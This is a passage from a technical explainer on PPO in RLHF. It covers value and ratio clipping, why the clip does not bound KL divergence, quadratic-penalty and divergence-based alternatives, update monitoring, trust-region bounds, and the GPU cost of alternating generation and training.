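The first token of the example response had a value prediction of 0.2 and a return of 0.98. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped prediction must stay between 0 and 0.4. If the prediction has risen to 0.5, the squared error is 0.23 without clipping and 0.34 with it. The program uses the larger error, which is constant, so its gradient is zero and this token stops moving the prediction towards 0.98 until the next batch. A fixed $\epsilon$ is harder to justify here than for the policy. Ratios have no units, but value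 predictions have the scale of the reward, so a change of 0.2 can be large with one reward model and negligible with another.

There is little evidence that clipping the value loss helps. Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of value clipping and three other implementation details on two simulated robots. They reported significant effects for reward scaling, network initialization and a decaying learning rate, but not for value clipping.

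The program multiplies the value loss by a coefficient, typically 0.5 to 1.0 according to Lambert, and adds the result to the policy loss. If the policy and the value model share weights, this coefficient determines how much each loss influences them. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks in their robot experiments and call the coefficient irrelevant there. Their full objective can also include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its choices. They left it out of those experiments, and Lambert's combined loss for RLHF also omits it.

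The order in which the program averages token losses over a minibatch also matters when responses differ in length. Lambert's example code averages within each response, then across responses, so a token in a 10-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 100-token response. A plain average over all tokens, as in the formula above, weights them equally. In either case, the mask must exclude prompt tokens and padding. Lambert lists failing to mask either one among the common silent bugs, because training runs normally while the models learn from text the policy didn't write.

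### Thirty-two steps on one batch

The program computes the gradient of the loss, and the optimizer uses it to update the weights. With 512 rollouts and minibatches of 64, each update epoch takes 8 steps, so four epochs take 32.

The probability ratios all equal 1 only at the first gradient step. No token can be outside the clipping interval then, so, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, the first step is identical to a step on the unclipped objective. That step changes the weights. The second minibatch contains responses that the policy has not trained on yet, but the old weights generated them, so the data are already slightly off-policy at step 2, even though no response is reused until step 9.

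The clip can therefore take effect in a run with only one update epoch, as long as the batch is split into several minibatches. With one epoch and one minibatch, each batch gets a single gradient step, and the clip never takes effect. Lambert describes PPO in that setting as a plain policy gradient method with GAE.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compares two widely used training libraries, verl and TRL. verl can split a batch into minibatches and reuse it for several epochs, while TRL's GRPO implementation supports only reuse. The same recipe may thus produce some clipping in verl and none in TRL, even though both runs report one update epoch. A description of a PPO run therefore needs to include the number of minibatches as well as epochs. For example, the summarization runs by Ziegler and colleagues used one minibatch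 per epoch and took four steps on each batch, so only the first step had ratios of exactly 1.

After the last step, the program discards the batch, and the new weights become the old policy. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, treat the whole update phase as estimating one large step from the weights before the phase to the weights after it. Standard PPO takes that step at its full length. Multiplying the step by other factors improved results by 5–10% over a heavily tuned PPO baseline on two suites of control problems, but not on a third suite, of simplified Atari games. None of the 14 tasks involved language modelling, but the result suggests that the weights at the end of the phase may not be the best ones for generating the next batch.

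### How much the clip contributes

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each and a million time steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clip with $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clip with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.76 |
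| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Clip with $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.70 |
| None | −0.39 |

The fixed and adaptive penalties each reduce the objective by a multiple of the KL divergence between the old and current policies. The adaptive version halves the multiple when the divergence after an update phase is below two thirds of a target, and doubles it when the divergence is above 1.5 times the target.

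The table strongly supports limiting the update in some way, but gives much weaker support for clipping in particular. Changing $\epsilon$ alone lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.70, a larger drop than the one from 0.82 to 0.74. The score in the last row is negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where the unrestricted version ended up much worse than a random policy.

Later experiments seem to conflict. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each entry in the following comparison. "Bare PPO" has the clip but lacks the extra details in OpenAI's implementation, such as reward scaling. PPO without the clip could use whichever combination of those details worked best.

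| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| Bare PPO | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO without the clip | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The version without the clip beat bare PPO on all three tasks and came close to standard PPO on two. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the clip isn't necessary for high performance. Wang and colleagues, however, call the clip indispensable because training failed on all of their robot tasks when they removed it or widened it to $\epsilon = 0.6$.

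The learning rates may explain most of this. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each algorithm separately. The policy learning rates they chose for PPO without the clip were five to seven and a half times lower than those for standard PPO, and they also capped the size of the gradient. The small steps kept the policy near the old one even without the clip. Schulman and colleagues held the other settings fixed when they removed the clip, and Wang and colleagues appear to have done the same. These results suggest that PPO needs something to limit the update, and that the clip makes it possible to use larger steps. RLHF runs use very low learning rates, between one and five millionths in Lambert's typical range, so the clip may matter less there than in robotics. None of these experiments trained a language model, so they can't confirm this.

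### What the clip does not limit

Once a token's probability ratio passes the edge of the clip interval in the direction that raises its objective, clipping zeroes the gradient from that token's policy loss term. This doesn't bound the ratio, which can still leave the interval in two ways.

A token's probability ratio can leave the clip range in a single step. The first step is unclipped, and clipping depends only on the ratio before a step, so the learning rate and the steepness of the objective determine how far the ratio moves. Once the ratio is outside the range and the token's gradient is zero, the token's own term in the objective does not push the ratio back.

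A token whose probability ratio is already outside the clipping range can drift further. Its own gradient is zero, but the gradients of other tokens still change the shared weights. Wang and colleagues prove that if the total gradient points in a direction that moves the ratio outward, a sufficiently small step will increase the ratio's distance from 1. Over a million samples, the total gradient pointed that way 25–45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum adds to the drift because optimizers such as Adam keep applying part of the gradients from earlier steps.

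With $\epsilon = 0.2$, Wang and colleagues measured maximum ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the interval at the end of an update phase. Engstrom and colleagues also found that maximum ratios consistently exceeded the limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small in their runs, which used settings tuned for high reward. So PPO can keep the policy close to the old one on average while the probabilities of individual actions change a lot.

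Even a perfect bound on the sampled token's ratio would not bound the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first one is in the batch. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 0.91 because the third token's probability has fallen almost to zero. By comparison, the first complete PPO update on a robot task in the 2017 paper produced a divergence of about 0.02. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence can grow without limit in this way whenever there are at least three actions, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands.

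The ratio is also an uneven measure of change. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples. A rare token that goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping interval, so PPO would block further increases although only 1% of the probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, which is inside the interval, so PPO would allow further decreases although 19% has moved. Blocking increases for rare tokens may slow exploration, since a policy that is discovering a better answer often has to make such tokens more likely.

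The paper proposes divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which uses an estimate of the divergence instead of the ratio to decide whether to remove a gradient. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that the simplest version limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A limit of 0.1 would keep the rare token's gradient and remove the common token's. This version doesn't solve the three-token problem above because it uses only the sampled token's probability. DPPO can also track the most likely tokens at each position, which would catch more of these shifts but require some extra computation.

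### A quadratic penalty instead of a clip

Wang and colleagues changed the objective so that a token outside the interval gets a gradient pointing back in. Their final version, which also replaces the ratio with the KL divergence, scored higher than PPO on five of six robot tasks. Çağatan and colleagues applied a related idea to language models. They replaced the clip with a quadratic penalty taken from an earlier method for simulated control:

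$$L^{\text{CFPO}}_t = \rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

The slope of the objective with respect to the ratio is $\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)$. For a positive advantage, the slope is zero at $\rho_t = 1+\epsilon$ and negative beyond it. For a negative advantage, the slope is zero at $\rho_t = 1-\epsilon$. Each token's objective is therefore highest at an edge of PPO's clipping interval, and if the ratio overshoots that edge, the gradient pushes it back.

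For the token with a ratio of 1.221 and an advantage of +0.35, PPO's slope is zero and the penalty objective's slope is about −0.04, which pulls the ratio slightly back toward 1. With an advantage of −0.35, PPO's slope is −0.35 and the penalty objective's is about −0.74. The penalty also acts inside the interval. At a ratio of 1.1, it halves the slope for a positive advantage, whereas PPO applies the full slope up to 1.2, so training with the penalty is slower at first. At a ratio of 1 the penalty has no slope, so the two objectives give the same update if there is only one optimizer step per batch.

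Çağatan and colleagues tested the change in RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a learned reward model. The baseline was a critic-free variant of PPO that keeps the clip and compares each response with the other response to the same prompt. They used the OpenRLHF library's default settings for both.

| | Before RLHF | Clip | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
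| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

The clipped run produced longer and longer answers, which inflated its raw win rate, and it lost more of the model's earlier abilities than the penalty run did. The penalty itself may not explain these differences, because the two runs also differed in how hard they optimized the reward. Reward rose quickly and then levelled off with the clip, but rose slowly and steadily with the penalty. A clipped run with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have kept more of its abilities, but Çağatan and colleagues don't report such a run. The similar Arena-Hard scores count somewhat against this explanation, since they suggest that the penalty run learned about as much of what the judge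 scores highly.

The penalty did less well in Çağatan and colleagues' mathematical experiments, which used automatically checked answers and GRPO as the baseline. It matched the clip on most benchmarks and stayed stable longer when each batch was reused for many epochs. But the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models scored lower with it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, partly because they more often left answers unfinished or switched languages. The largest model in any of their experiments had 8 billion parameters, and Çağatan and colleagues leave open whether the slower updates would become too restrictive in larger and longer runs.

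### Monitoring the updates

Since the objective guarantees so little about how far the policy moves, programs measure the movement during the update phase.

The **clip fraction** is the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clipping interval. Some programs count only the tokens whose gradient was removed by clipping, which gives a lower number. Lambert treats a value above 50% as a sign that the policy is changing too fast. A value of 0% means clipping has no effect, which is normal with one step per batch. With many steps, 0% may indicate a bug, such as using the stored log-probabilities instead of the current ones, which keeps every ratio near 1.

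The **approximate KL divergence** to the old policy measures how far the policy has moved from it on average. An exact value would require the full distribution over the vocabulary at every position, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. One estimate is the average of the old log-probability minus the new one, but this can be negative on a finite batch. OpenAI's 2019 code logs half the average squared difference in log-probability, which is never negative. In a run of that code that Hugging Face recorded, the logged value was +0.0004, while the first estimate would have been about −0.005. The divergence to the old policy starts at zero in every update phase, unlike the divergence to the reference model.

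These measurements helped Hugging Face find a problem that the reward curve alone would not have explained. The Adam optimizer divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. TensorFlow and PyTorch add this constant at different points in the calculation, so the same setting produces larger early steps in PyTorch. Hugging Face ran both versions of Adam on the same recorded responses and rewards and compared the policies after two epochs.

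| | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.0004 | 0.0024 |
| Clip fraction | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The two versions reached similar final performance with the small GPT-2 model. With the largest GPT-2 model, the PyTorch version produced much bigger early spikes, and in one run the divergence from the reference model reached 17.5, almost three times the target of 6. Both versions used the same objective and clip.

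**Entropy** measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split gives 0.33. Entropy normally falls as the policy learns which answers score well, but a policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same response every time, so new batches contain little to compare. Çağatan and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster with GRPO than with the quadratic penalty in their mathematical runs, even when the two reached similar rewards and similar divergences from the old policy. Tracking entropy can therefore reveal a difference that the clip fraction and the KL estimate miss.

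*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking the approximate KL because it detects destructive policy movement even with clipping. A program can also check the KL after each minibatch or epoch and skip the remaining steps on that batch once it passes a threshold. This early stopping halts the gradients of all tokens at once, including gradients that would push clipped tokens further outside the clip range, which clipping alone can't prevent. However, it can't undo the step that crossed the threshold, and it makes the number of steps per batch vary. A run configured for 32 steps per batch might take 12 on one batch and all 32 on the next, so the configured number of epochs becomes an upper limit.

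## Why the policy that generates the data is held fixed during the updates

The old policy generates the rollout batch, but the weights change at every optimizer step. The usual justification for training on this batch is that it remains useful as long as the new policy stays close to the old one. The argument starts from an exact formula for how much better one policy is than another.

### The gain of a new policy over an old one

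Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of the responses that policy $\pi$ writes, and let $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the average reward still to come when the old policy continues from state $s$. With this perfect value function, a token's advantage is the TD residual from the rollout phase:

$$A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t).$$

When these advantages are added up over a response, almost all the value terms cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the response's total reward minus $V_{\text{old}}(s_1)$, the value of the prompt. This holds for any response, whichever policy wrote it. Averaging over the new policy's responses gives

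$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Kakade and Langford used this identity in 2002. Schulman, Levine and colleagues built TRPO, PPO's direct predecessor, on it in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). The average in the identity is over responses from the new policy, but the batch contains only responses from the old one.

The states, which in a language model are text prefixes (the prompt and the response so far), cause most of the trouble. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of reaching a prefix as the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of each token after it. A policy that changes its first few words therefore changes the prefixes that all its later tokens follow. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the probability that a response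 passes through prefix $s$, the identity becomes

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

The batch contains prefixes in the old policy's proportions, $d_{\text{old}}$. TRPO and PPO use those proportions instead, which gives a substitute called the surrogate objective:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\,A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

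Apart from the averaging over tokens, this is PPO's objective without the clip. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the change in token probabilities after each prefix, but nothing corrects for the change in how often the new policy would generate each prefix.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead training. Suppose the old policy opens 10% of its responses with a greeting and the other 90% with the answer, and both openings earn the same reward on average. An update changes the text that follows each opening, which raises the average reward by 0.1 after a direct opening and lowers it by 0.3 after a greeting. The surrogate uses the old proportions, so it rises by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. But if the same update also raises the share of greetings to 60%, the policy's actual average reward changes by 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.14.

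An exact correction would multiply each token's term by the ratios of all the tokens before it, giving every prefix its proper weight. But these products can quickly become very large or very small. A hundred tokens with ratios of 1.05 give a weight of about 131, and a hundred with ratios of 0.95 give about 0.006, so a few responses would dominate the batch. PPO uses only each token's own ratio, which avoids this noise but leaves some error in how prefixes are weighted.

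### How fast the error grows

Subtracting the surrogate from the true gain leaves

$$\sum_s \big[d_\pi(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s)\big]\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

Each term is the product of the bracket and the inner sum, and both are zero when the policies are equal. The bracket is zero because the two policies then give each prefix the same probability. The inner sum is zero because a policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices. For a small change in the policy, both factors grow roughly in proportion to the change, so the error grows with the square of the change.

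The surrogate therefore has the same gradient as the true objective at the old policy. A small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true objective, but "Trust Region Policy Optimization" points out that this doesn't tell us how big a step is safe.

A response of two tokens can show how the surrogate's error grows with the square of the change in the policy. Suppose the first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and only the response AC earns a reward of 1. The old policy chooses every token with a probability of 0.5, so its average reward is 0.25. If an update raises the probability of A, and of C after A, to 0.6, the average reward rises to 0.36. The true gain is 0.11, and the surrogate gives 0.10. If the update instead raises both probabilities to 0.9, the true gain is 0.56, and the surrogate gives 0.40. The change in the probabilities is four times as large as in the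 first update, and the error is sixteen times as large, at 0.16 instead of 0.01.

Kakade and Langford proved a limit on the error for one kind of update, in which the new policy is a mixture of the old policy and another one. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies. They measured the distance between two distributions by the total variation (TV) divergence, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their bound becomes infinite without discounting, which is how RLHF normally runs, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

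$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest TV divergence between the two policies after any prefix. A proof in the TRPO paper shows where such a bound comes from. Two policies with a TV divergence of at most $D$ can be sampled jointly so that they pick the same token with probability at least $1-D$. The chance that their texts differ before token $t$ is then at most $(t-1)D$. Summing this over all positions gives a factor of about $T^2/2$, and the inner sum contributes the second factor of $D$.

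By the same reasoning, changes to early tokens are more harmful, because they alter the prefix for every later token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues for this reason against using one limit for every position in a long response.

### What the bound can promise for a language model

Under this bound, an update that raises the surrogate by more than the penalty must also raise the true reward. For long responses, the penalty is far too large for this to be a practical way to train safely. Li and colleagues consider a response of 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 after any prefix. The classical bound then allows an error of 1,677 in a quantity that can't change by more than 1. They derive several tighter bounds, but even the best allows an error of 4.1 in a favourable version of the same case.

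The classical bound is smaller for short responses. At the same divergence, it is about 0.28 for 53 tokens, the length in Hugging Face's summarization runs. However, PPO doesn't keep the policies that close. The TV divergence after a prefix is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy, so *Rethinking the Trust Region* describes the clip as a limit on a one-sample estimate of that divergence. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence could reach 0.1, and the bound for 53 tokens would then be about 55.

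Measuring the average KL divergence doesn't help, because the bound depends on the largest divergence after any prefix. Li and colleagues prove this with a prefix that the old policy almost never reaches. The two policies can differ greatly after that prefix while the average over the old policy's responses stays close to zero. Removing a clipped token's gradient doesn't restore the guarantee either, since the two policies remain as far apart as before.

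Schulman and colleagues departed from the theory in 2015 because the penalty it recommended would have made the steps very small. Their method, TRPO, instead limits the average KL divergence to a chosen value. PPO departs further from the theory. Tan and colleagues mention a separate theory, mirror learning, in which the clipped objective has guarantees of improvement without defining a formal trust region (an area around the old policy that updates may not leave). But the bound from which the stability argument starts doesn't guarantee improvement in an ordinary PPO run on a language model. It gives a reason why distance from the old policy should matter, though experiments are needed to find how much distance is tolerable.

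*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) reports the broadest such experiment, which trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks and compared several policy losses. PPO did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which weights each token's gradient by a capped ratio but doesn't otherwise limit the update, did worse on all five. Andrychowicz and colleagues think this is probably because these two losses don't handle data that becomes off-policy during an iteration well. The V-trace result suggests that correcting for the old data isn't enough without a limit on the update, but it isn't a clean test because capping the ratio makes the correction inexact.

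### Why the ratio needs a fixed denominator

PPO uses the probability ratio to measure how far the current policy has moved from the old one, which works only if the denominator stays fixed. The third token of the example response from the rollout phase had a stored log-probability of −2.0. Suppose each optimizer step raises the token's log-probability under the current policy by 0.05.

With a fixed denominator, the ratio is 1.16 after three steps and 1.22 after four. The clip then stops the token's gradient, as in the previous section.

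Suppose the program replaced the stored log-probability with the current one before every step. The ratio would start at 1 each time, so the clip would never act and the objective would not account for the earlier steps. After 32 steps, the log-probability would have risen by 1.6 to −0.4, and the token's probability would be 67%, about five times the original 13.5%.

The example simplifies in two ways. As the previous section described, the gradients of other tokens also change this token's probability. Also, when a program splits the batch into eight minibatches and makes four passes, each response is used in only four of the 32 steps, and the other 28 affect the token only through the weights it shares with other text. A steady rise of 0.05 is therefore a bad case, but it is possible if the gradients from many responses in the batch raise the same token's probability.

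Resetting the denominator would also remove the correction for old data. Every step would then follow the plain policy gradient on responses that the current policy didn't generate, which is the error in the two-token example from the first section. The PPO paper reports that repeated steps of this kind gave results similar to or worse than using the ratio without a clip or penalty, but it doesn't show the measurements.

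So the denominator has to stay fixed for the whole batch, and the log-probabilities stored in the rollout phase provide it.

### Why the rewards and advantages stay fixed too

The surrogate uses $A_{\text{old}}$, the advantages of the old policy. PPO computes the rewards and advantages once, before the first update step, so everything in the batch describes that policy.

Recomputing the rewards during the updates would change the KL penalty but not the reward model's score, since the finished text and the reward model stay the same. The third token received a bonus of 0.05 because its log-probability was 0.5 lower under the old policy than under the reference model. Once its log-probability under the current policy has risen to −1.8, the gap is 0.3 and a recomputed bonus would be 0.03. Each step would then optimize a slightly different reward for a response that an earlier policy wrote. Fixing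 the penalty is an approximation, because the penalty depends on the policy. It still gives the right gradient at the old policy, so the error is small for small updates, as with the surrogate.

The case for fixing the advantages is weaker, because they also depend on the value model, which improves during the update phase. Suppose one pass over the batch raises the value model's predictions for the example's three tokens. Recomputing the advantages and returns with GAE, using $\lambda = 0.95$ and the same rewards, gives the following values.

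| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value prediction, stored | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Value prediction, after one pass | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, stored | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Advantage, recomputed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Return, stored | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Return, recomputed | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The advantages shrink by between a third and more than half, because the value model's predictions are now closer to the good outcome. The returns, which are the value model's training targets, hardly change.

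Fixing the target is meant to keep it from shifting as the value model's predictions change, and how much this matters depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's target is its own reward plus the next prediction, so it would jump from 0.38 to 0.68 if it weren't fixed. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is a sum of rewards and doesn't depend on the predictions.

Recomputing the advantages is also consistent with the surrogate, because the rewards still come from the old policy's responses and the value model learns to predict that policy's results. A better value model therefore gives a better estimate of the same $A_{\text{old}}$.

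Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of handling the collected experience on their control tasks. The first, from OpenAI's original PPO code, computes all advantages before splitting the experience into single time steps and shuffling them, because shuffling destroys the order that GAE needs. The second recomputes the advantages at the start of every pass, and the other two keep stretches of experience together. Recomputing performed best. The researchers conclude that outdated advantages can hurt performance and recommend recomputing them once per pass.

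It's unclear whether this applies to RLHF. Minibatches there usually contain whole responses, so the program can recompute advantages at any point by running the value model over the batch again, which takes much less compute than generating new text. But a large value model could start to memorize the batch. With $\lambda = 1$, a value model that predicts every stored return exactly makes every recomputed advantage zero, and the policy stops learning from that batch. The control tasks used small networks, so they didn't test this. The question hardly arises in GRPO, which has no value model to improve.

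### Where strict alternation is optional

The argument so far requires a fixed record of the policy that generated each batch, but it doesn't require generation to stop during the updates, or the same policy to be used to limit those updates.

The simplest exception is a run that takes one optimizer step per batch. The policy still generates the batch before the step, but no further updates on that batch follow, so nothing has to be held fixed. The clip never acts in such a run, so the policy loss doesn't need stored log-probabilities.

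A less obvious exception is to use different policies for the two purposes that the old policy serves in PPO. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out that the old policy supplies the denominator that corrects for old data and is also the reference point for measuring how far an update has gone. The correction requires the policy that generated the data, but with a modified objective, any recent policy can be the reference point.

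Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of the policy's weights as the centre, and updated it after every gradient step. Unlike the reset that failed above, this average lags behind the policy, by about eight steps in their default setting. If a token's log-probability rose by 0.05 per step, its ratio to a policy eight steps back would be about $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49, so the clip would already have taken effect. The token can move again as the centre catches up. The clip therefore limits how fast the policy changes, instead of limiting how far it goes on one batch as it does with a fixed centre.

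Hilton and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. They chose the averaging rate using eight of the games, and the moving average beat the standard version on each of the other eight, for both PPO and a related algorithm. The gains were small, and the extra network passes increased PPO's computation by about 30%, not counting the computation needed to run the games. They conclude that the usual explanation of PPO is slightly wrong, because the policy has to stay close to some recent policy, but not necessarily the one that collected the data. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the 2015 TRPO results, where limiting the distance from the data-collecting policy helped, and suggest that such limits were easier to tune at the time.

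The updates don't have to start from the old policy either. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues collected a batch, then moved the weights in the direction of recent updates before taking the first gradient step. They still computed the objective's ratios against the policy that had generated the batch. This brought a moderate improvement on one of their three suites of control problems, and no improvement but no obvious harm on the other two.

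The theory also allows for older data. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) describes an off-policy version of TRPO that Meng and colleagues developed for data from a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier policies. This version involves the policy that generated the data, the policy about to be updated and the new policy. The ratio uses the probabilities of the policy that generated the data, while the advantages must be those of the policy about to be updated. The new policy's performance still has a lower bound, and raising that bound guarantees improvement. For language models, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the familiar bound for a behaviour policy and a target policy. This bound does not require the behaviour policy to be the latest one or to have stopped generating data.

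Strict alternation gives each update phase the best starting point, because the behaviour policy and the policy in training are identical before the first step. A batch from an older policy uses up part of the tolerable distance before training on it begins. If an update phase moves the policy by a TV divergence of up to 0.01, $D$ in the bound is 0.01 with a fresh batch. If the policy that generated the batch was already 0.01 away from the current policy when the phase began, $D$ can reach 0.02, and the possible error is four times as large.

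## What the separation saves in computation and data

Generating text and training on it place different demands on a GPU, the type of processor that usually runs language models. A program that alternates between the two can arrange its hardware to suit each. Generation is usually slower, so taking several optimizer steps on each batch spreads the generation time over more updates.

### Two kinds of work

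To generate a token, a GPU must read all of the policy's weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model is about 14 GB at two bytes per weight. An Nvidia A100 reads roughly 2,000 GB per second, so reading the weights once takes about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. A GPU generating a single response therefore spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory. Generating many responses at once is more efficient because the GPU can generate one token for every response each time it reads the weights. By this estimate, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the GPU generates about 150 responses at once.

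GPU memory often limits how many responses the program can generate at once. The program stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 1 GB for a prompt and response totaling 2,048 tokens. An A100 GPU has at most 80 GB of memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of weights and KV caches as the main limit on rollout speed.

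During training, the GPU processes all positions of the finished text in parallel, so one read of the weights serves thousands of tokens and arithmetic limits the speed. But training a model takes much more memory than running it. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *HybridFlow*, the paper behind the verl library, that the reward and reference models need only their weights, while the policy and value models also need gradients and optimizer state. In their experiments, each weight takes two bytes and its gradient four, and the Adam optimizer keeps two running averages of four bytes each. A 7-billion-parameter policy therefore needs 98 GB, as does a value model of that size. The two frozen models add 14 GB each, for a total of 224 GB, compared with the 56 GB Lambert gives for the weights alone.

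The phases also suit different ways of dividing a model among GPUs. Training may split a 7-billion-parameter model into eight parts across eight GPUs, but generation tends to run faster with four copies of the model, each split into two parts and working on different prompts. In a test on 16 GPUs, Sheng and colleagues kept the eight-way split for training and varied the split for generation. Using two parts instead of eight cut generation time by 60% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and using four cut it by 36% for a 13-billion-parameter model. Using even fewer parts didn't help further, because each GPU then had to hold a larger KV cache.

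### Switching between the phases

When both phases share the same GPUs, the program has to rearrange the policy twice per iteration. HybridFlow does this as follows.

1. The GPUs exchange parts of the newly trained weights until each has the portion it needs for generation.
2. The program distributes the prompts among the copies of the policy, which generate the responses.
3. It moves the KV cache to the computer's main memory, which frees GPU memory, and collects the responses.
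4. The value, reference and reward models process the finished text.
5. The program returns the policy to its training layout and runs the optimizer steps. The new weights then go back to step 1.

DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier system from Microsoft, also uses the same GPUs for both phases, but according to Sheng and colleagues, it gathers the whole policy on every GPU during the switch. HybridFlow chooses its two layouts so that the weights each GPU holds for training are among those it needs for generation. For a 14 GB policy on 16 GPUs, split into eight parts for training and two for generation, Sheng and colleagues' formulas give about 13 GB of incoming data per GPU for DeepSpeed-Chat and 5 GB for HybridFlow. The policy's weights occupy up to 14 GB per GPU in DeepSpeed-Chat and 7 GB in HybridFlow.

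The alternative is to keep a second copy of the policy on separate GPUs and send it the new weights after each update phase. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *OpenRLHF* using vLLM, a program for fast text generation. They timed PPO on Llama 2 models with 1,024 prompts and one update epoch, using 16 GPUs for the smallest model and 32 for the others.

| Model size | Generation | Sending weights | Scoring | Training | Total (seconds) |
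|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 263 | 4 | 33 | 171 | 471 |
| 13 billion | 372 | 10 | 30 | 197 | 609 |
| 34 billion | 721 | 35 | 326 | 444 | 1,526 |
| 70 billion | 2,253 | 112 | 323 | 1,801 | 4,489 |

Sending the weights took 1–2.5% of the time. The switch took 8–12% in DeepSpeed-Chat, which Hu and colleagues had tuned for the comparison. Sheng and colleagues report a much less favourable figure for separate GPUs, where the transfer took up to 36% of an iteration for a 70-billion-parameter policy. Both teams were comparing their own software with rival systems, but the absolute times are not far apart. Sheng and colleagues' largest reported saving implies a transfer of about 88 seconds in OpenRLHF, against the 112 seconds in the table. Their clusters had up to 128 GPUs, which probably shortened the rest of the iteration and so raised the transfer's share. A transfer takes about the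 same time however many responses the batch contains, so its share falls as batches get larger.

In PPO tests by Sheng and colleagues, putting all four models on the same GPUs was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs. With 96 or more, separating some of the models was often faster, because the fixed batch was too small to keep every GPU busy.

### The arithmetic of reuse

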